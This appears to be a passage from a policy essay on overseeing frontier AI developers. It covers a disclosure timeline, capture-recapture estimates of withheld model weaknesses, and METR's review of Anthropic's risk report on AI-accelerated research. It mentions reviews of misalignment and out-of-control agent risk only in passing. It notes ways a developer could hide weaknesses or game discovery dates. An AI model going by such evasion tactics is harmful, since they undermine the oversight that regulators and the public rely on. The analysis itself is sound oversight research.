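| 6 | The developer promises to rerun its safety tests in a more realistic form by day 20 | A specialist proposes the date and a second official approves it | The promise and what would count as keeping it |
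| 12 | The institute finds that the effect is strongest for questions about biology. An older experiment at the developer had shown this | The referral officer accepts that another team ran it, and allows five days for a correction | The older experiment, its date and the correction |
| 20 | The developer hasn't rerun the tests and asks for ten more days | The second official refuses, because the launch is still set for day 30 | The request and the refusal |
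| 21 | The trigger for a missed date applies | The referral officer informs the enforcer | A copy of everything the enforcer receives |
| 22 | The enforcer tells the developer to hold the launch until it has rerun the tests | The enforcer | The order, its reasons and how to appeal |

The enforcer may penalise the developer for the missed date. It may use the disclosure to argue that the developer published misleading scores for an earlier model only if the sealed index shows that the enforcer already had the evidence.

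The weakest point is between day 3 and day 6, when the developer has protection but has promised nothing. It could move the launch up to day 5 without breaking any agreement. The law could end protection for any developer that releases the model before agreeing to a plan.

The procedure also delays the enforcer, which hears 18 days after the institute does. A single agency would have known on day 3, but only if the developer had been willing to tell it.

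### Estimating what a developer left out

A count of disclosures doesn't show how much a developer withheld, because nobody outside the company knows how many weaknesses there were to disclose. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

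With a developer, the two catches are two lists. In an invented example, the developer discloses 30 weaknesses in a model. Independent testers, who haven't seen its list, find 20, and 12 of these are on both lists. The developer therefore disclosed 12 of the testers' 20, or 60%. If those 20 are a fair sample, it disclosed about 60% of all the weaknesses, and there must be about 50:

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

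The lists contain 38 different weaknesses between them, so the estimate implies that 12 more are on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a weakness the developer disclosed is no more or less likely than any other to turn up on the testers' list. A developer that hides weaknesses breaks this assumption, because it will choose ones that testers would probably miss and disclose those they would find anyway. If it hides 20 that the testers also miss, on top of the estimated 50, the true total is 70 and it has disclosed 43%. The calculation still uses 30, 20 and 12, so it still gives 60%. It would also give 60% with 100 hidden weaknesses, although the true share would be 20%. When there is a risk of hiding, 60% is better read as an upper limit.

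The testers' access affects how serious this problem is. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which testers see only a model's answers, from white-box access, which includes its weights, training data and documentation. Testers with black-box access have almost no chance of finding some weaknesses, however long they work.

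The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. If the testers read the developer's list first and looked elsewhere, the overlap might fall to 6. The estimated total would then be 100, and an honest developer would appear to have disclosed only 30%. So the testers should finish their list before they see the developer's. But it is also good practice to tell testers about known weaknesses at the start, so an institute might need two teams to do both.

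Even if the lists are independent, 20 findings are a small sample, and a simple 95% interval for the share disclosed runs from about 36% to 81%. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of whether two descriptions refer to the same weakness. If 2 of the 12 matches were wrong, the estimated total would rise to 60 and the share disclosed would fall to 50%.

A weakness may be missing from the developer's list because the developer didn't know about it, rather than because it withheld it. The testers found 20 weaknesses, and the developer had disclosed 12 of them. If five of the other eight appear in its internal records, it knew of 17 and disclosed 71% of those. The five it withheld would concern a regulator worried about candour, while the three it missed suggest that it should test more.

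### Dates and internal records

Two other measures don't require independent lists, but they do require access to the developer's records. One is the number of days from internal discovery to disclosure. The regulator has to separate when a problem began, when the developer noticed it and when it told someone. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed earlier, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Counting all eleven months as withholding would include time when Anthropic didn't know about the gap. But counting only from discovery would make a developer that rarely checks its safeguards look better than it should, so a regulator should record both the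 length of the gap and the time from discovery to disclosure.

Developers could also game the discovery date by treating a finding as unconfirmed until they were ready to disclose it. The discovery date should be the date of the first written record, even if that is an engineer's message to a colleague. The average must also include risks that the developer never disclosed. Otherwise, a developer that reported ten minor problems within two days and withheld five serious ones would look very prompt.

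The other measure compares what a developer reported with what its records contain. Auditors can draw a random sample of internal test results, pick out those that met the agreed standard for disclosure, and check how many reached the regulator. They need to know what the records cover. After Anthropic reported three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar published a follow-up letter asking which models, dates and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. A sample will make a developer look more open than it is if the records are incomplete or if the company's lawyers discourage people from writing things down.

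### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is an example of this comparison. On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report whose topics included how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration. The public version of the risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2".

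METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

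The public wording therefore made the acceleration sound smaller than the private figures suggested. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

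The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so a trigger limited to false statements would not have applied. A trigger for known omissions might have applied, because a reader who knew the company thought it might already be above two could have reached a different conclusion about the threshold. METR found the omission because it could compare the two versions, and a second list of weaknesses would not have revealed it. METR's review appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the public report.

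In the main assessment, published the same day, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Because that range is so wide, the fault in the August report lies more in how it presented the uncertainty than in the number. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may not have prompted this, since Cotra notes that the company had already said it might "imminently" do so.

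METR had far better access than most outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which METR disclosed. A regulator could ask every evaluator to list such refusals as a simple measure of what developers withhold.

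The public can check much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence for METR's conclusions, explaining that the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic's reason is credible, since a rival could learn from those details which methods work. But the same redactions would also hide any evidence that METR had misjudged the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

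How much developers withhold probably depends largely on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redactions generally hid nothing important to its conclusions. Information about that risk is less useful to a competitor than research methods are.

The terms of access have also changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic redacted nothing. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes terms that Anthropic announced in October. The company gave up its veto and may ask for redactions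 only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August, before the announcement.

METR can't punish Anthropic, and it learned things that the company kept from the public, which fits the candour prediction. But Anthropic could also stop METR from publishing what it learned, so the company's openness may have depended more on that control than on METR's inability to punish it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, the same pressure that AISI and CAISI face.

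### How to test separation fairly

A government could test whether separation makes developers more candid by introducing it in stages. With six developers, two chosen at random would get the same protection every six months until all six had it. At each stage, researchers would compare the protected developers with those still waiting. The order would need to be random because otherwise the most open companies would probably volunteer first.

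The main measure should be the share of serious, known weaknesses that each developer disclosed within, say, 14 days. Auditors would calculate it from internal records without knowing which developers had protection. They would need equal access to all six developers, and the institute would have to test each developer's models equally hard. Otherwise a rise in disclosure might come from better detection. Other researchers could look for regulatory capture by comparing drafts of the institute's reports from before and after its private talks with a developer, and counting the changes that had no technical reason. The government should publish all these measures in advance so that nobody could pick the most flattering one later.

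Even a well-run test would give weak evidence, because there are so few developers. In the simplest version, three of the six get protection first. The clearest possible ranking in favour of separation would have all three disclosing a larger share than any of the others. But there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if separation had no effect, this ranking would still occur by chance one time in 20. With four developers, two of them protected, it would occur one time in six.

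Introducing protection in three stages helps, since there are 90 possible orders for six companies. More disclosures from each company help much less, because forty reports from one developer may all follow from a single decision by its chief lawyer and so count as little more than one observation. Researchers also can't easily find more cases elsewhere. According to *Trust but Verify*, the study led by Scott Singer, California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. These probably cover many of the same companies.

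A lawsuit against one developer could make all six more cautious. A developer due to get protection in July might also withhold bad news from the spring until then. Its disclosures would then jump in July, and separation would appear to have worked even if it had only delayed them. The internal discovery dates would reveal the delay.

Researchers could get more comparisons by protecting different kinds of findings at different times, for example cybersecurity weaknesses first at one company and biological ones first at another. This assumes each company treats the two kinds of findings separately. If the same lawyers were equally cautious about every disclosure, they might hold back the protected findings too, and the test would show no effect even though full protection would have changed their advice.
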